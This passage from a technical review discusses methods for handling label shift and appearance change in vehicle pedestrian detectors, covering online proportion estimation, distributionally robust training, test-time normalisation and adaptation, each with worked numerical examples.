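and adds one to the count of the class with the highest result. On CIFAR-10 with vector scaling, 2,500 labeled images and mild shift (α = 10), its mean squared error was 0.35 thousandths, compared with 1.03 for EM. But LEIP is not a method for streams. It first sorts the whole test set by confidence, and Zhang and colleagues leave streaming to future work.

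The same rule could fail badly if applied to each crop as it arrives. In the running example, a crop called "pedestrian" is eight times as common among pedestrians as among cars. After correction, "pedestrian" is the likelier class for that crop only if the running share of pedestrians is above one ninth. If a stretch of empty road pushes the share below 11%, the rule counts every later crop as a car, and the estimate can never recover. Online EM avoids this problem because it adds the corrected score instead of counting the likelier class, so a crop called "pedestrian" raises the share a little even when "car" is likelier.

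*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* moves the decision threshold, which is equivalent to correcting the scores when there are two classes. Its method, OBIL, converts each score into the likelihood ratio p(x|pedestrian)/p(x|car), which doesn't depend on the class proportions. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the classifier should label a crop "pedestrian" when this ratio exceeds (1 − q)/q, where q is the current proportion of crops that show pedestrians. This threshold is 9 when q is 10% and 1.5 when q is 40%.

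OBIL estimates q from its own confident predictions, so it shares some of the risk of LEIP's counts. The paper proves that if the proportions change smoothly and few inputs lie close to the decision boundary, the total extra loss over T decisions, compared with knowing q throughout, grows at most in proportion to √(T log T). The extra loss per decision therefore shrinks as the stream gets longer. This guarantee does not cover abrupt changes, such as a turn from a highway into a shopping street.

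CUSUM, online-FMAPLS, LEIP and OBIL all assume that objects in each class keep the same appearance. They therefore don't avoid the error described earlier, in which fog makes pedestrians seem rarer than they are, and updating online only produces this wrong estimate sooner.

### Training for the worst nearby mix

A developer can also avoid estimating the proportions. In *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind LEIP) train a single classifier to do well under every class mix close to the source. One of their motives is a vehicle detection camera that meets a continuously changing mix as it crosses a city. With L_y for the average loss on class y, training solves

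min over the network, max over π: Σ_y π(y) L_y, with KL(π, p) ≤ r

The class mix π is the worst one within a distance r of the source proportions p. Training alternates between updating the network and updating π. The network update is an ordinary training step with each example weighted by π(y)/p(y). The update to π multiplies each π(y) by a factor that increases exponentially with the loss on class y, so difficult classes gain weight. If π is then farther than r from p, the update pulls it back toward p. Finally, the update rescales the proportions to sum to 1.

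In the running example, a radius r of 0.1 covers every mix with up to about 26% pedestrians. Covering the 40% pedestrian share after the match would take a radius of 0.31.

Zhang and colleagues trained a standard network on ImageNet and then searched for the class mix within a given distance that caused the most errors. Compared with ordinary training, their method lowered this worst-case error by about 8 points on the training images but by only about 2.5 points on new ones. It also did better than giving all classes equal weight. A distance limit of 0.1 worked best, and training became unstable at larger values. Byrd and Lipton's finding that class weights lose their effect in deep networks may explain part of why the improvement was smaller on new images.

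With only two classes, choosing the right threshold offers similar protection without retraining. If the classifier misses 15% of pedestrians and mistakes 15% of cars for pedestrians, its error rate is 15% under every class mix. However, this threshold gives a higher error rate when the mix is ordinary. In the source, for instance, the classifier with error rates of 20% and 10% is wrong only 11% of the time.

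Robust training also assumes that objects' appearance stays fixed. It protects against changes in how often each class appears, such as a crowd of pedestrians after a match, but not against fog unless the training data already includes foggy images.

### Adapting to appearance during operation

Test-time adaptation mostly addresses changes in how images look rather than label shift. It updates a deployed detector using the unlabeled images it receives, usually by adjusting a small number of parameters.

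Many methods work through batch normalization, which subtracts a mean from each feature and divides by a standard deviation. A network normally uses the values from its training data. After deployment, it can use the values from current images instead. In the simplest case, fog multiplies a feature by t and adds a constant a, which changes the mean μ to tμ + a and the standard deviation σ to tσ. Normalizing with the new values gives

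(tz + a − (tμ + a)) / (tσ) = (z − μ) / σ

so the effect of the fog disappears completely. In real fog t depends on distance, and one pair of values per feature can't undo that.

Other methods change the parameters by training. TENT adjusts the normalization layers to make the network's predictions more confident. Teacher–student methods train on pseudo-labels, but *Continual Adaptation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes them as slow because they run two networks and process distorted copies of each image. Repeated training under changing conditions can also cause forgetting, so a detector that has adapted to night may perform worse by day. The SKIP method therefore uses two criteria to decide when to skip an update.

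Li and colleagues instead generate new parameters for each image. They add two small correction matrices to the weights W in several layers of the detector:

W + A₁B₁ − A₂B₂

The first product should capture features that stay the same across conditions, and the second, which the formula subtracts, should capture features specific to the current condition. Because the matrices A and B are narrow, each product needs few parameters. For a 256-by-256 weight matrix and a width of 4, it needs 2,048 instead of 65,536. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into useful values step by step, generates these parameters from the current image and the current corrections.

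The developer trains the generator on source data and then freezes it. Freezing should make it harder for a run of unusual images to corrupt the generator, but the generator has not been trained on any target conditions missing from the source data. Li and colleagues report that the method works on several sequences of changing conditions, including Diverse-Weather, a benchmark of urban scenes. The fog experiment by Abedi and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that a recent detector can gain only modestly from adapting during operation.

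### When a run of one class misleads the adaptation

Normalization can treat a change in the class mix as a change in appearance. Suppose a feature averages 2 for pedestrians and 0 for cars, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. With 10% pedestrians, the feature's overall mean is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 1.17. With 40% pedestrians, these become 0.8 and 1.4, even though neither class looks any different.

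A classifier that labels an object a pedestrian when its original feature is above 1 finds 84% of pedestrians. After the match, the updated normalization gives a feature of 1.76 the normalized value that 1 used to have. The network's later layers haven't changed, so the cutoff on the original feature rises to 1.76, and the classifier finds only 59% of pedestrians, just when there are more of them. Without adaptation, it would still find 84%.

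The effect should be smaller in a detector that normalizes over whole images, because pedestrians cover only a small part of each. But the mix of road, buildings and trees also changes along a drive, which can shift these values in the same way.

Training a detector during operation can make its errors worse. On a highway with no pedestrians, a network trained to make confident predictions can do so by classifying every ambiguous shape as a car. Updates from pseudo-labels reinforce this bias until the highway ends, and the network may then give low scores to the first pedestrians in the next town. This may be one reason why test-time methods did badly under severe label shift in *RLSbench*.

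A class-balanced method adapts on a small memory of recent examples, with a fixed number from each predicted class, instead of on the latest images. The class proportions in the memory have to match those in the data used to compute the original normalization values. In the example, the network was trained with 10% pedestrians, so a memory with equal numbers of pedestrians and cars would lower recall further, to 51%, while a memory with 10% pedestrians would leave it at 84%. *RLSbench* avoids this mismatch by balancing the classes in both the source and target data.

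The memory can only sort objects by predicted class, though. It never stores pedestrians the detector misses at night, and those it does store are the easiest to recognize. Because the memory also holds older images, a detector that adapts using it adjusts to a sudden change in light more slowly than one that uses only the latest frame.

Li and colleagues also handle classes separately, pulling the features of each target object toward the average source feature of its class to prevent forgetting. An increase in pedestrians therefore doesn't shift the features of cars, as it does in methods that align all features at once. But the target objects have no labels, so the method must rely on predicted classes. If the detector mistakes a poorly lit pedestrian for a car, the update pulls that pedestrian's features toward those of cars and reinforces the error.

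### Following class mix and appearance together

The test-time loss of Li and colleagues contains no term for class proportions, and the online label shift methods don't adapt the network's features. The method of Chapman and colleagues, which uses a predicted class ratio to choose pseudo-labels, comes closest to both accounting for class proportions and adapting features in a detector. But it averages over a collection of target images and trains on them offline, so it doesn't adapt as a car moves from street to street.

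When the two kinds of correction run side by side, each update of the network can change the error rates and calibration that BBSE and EM rely on. The developer could remeasure the error rates on stored source images after every update, but the results would reflect the adapted network's performance in the old conditions, not in the fog it has just adapted to.

A more modest system would keep the network fixed and use a separate confusion matrix for each condition, as described earlier. It would select the matrix using a clock, a light sensor or a weather classifier, and estimate the pedestrian share over a sliding window of about a minute. It would still need a fallback for weather it has no matrix for, such as leaving the scores uncorrected and lowering the threshold for reporting a pedestrian.
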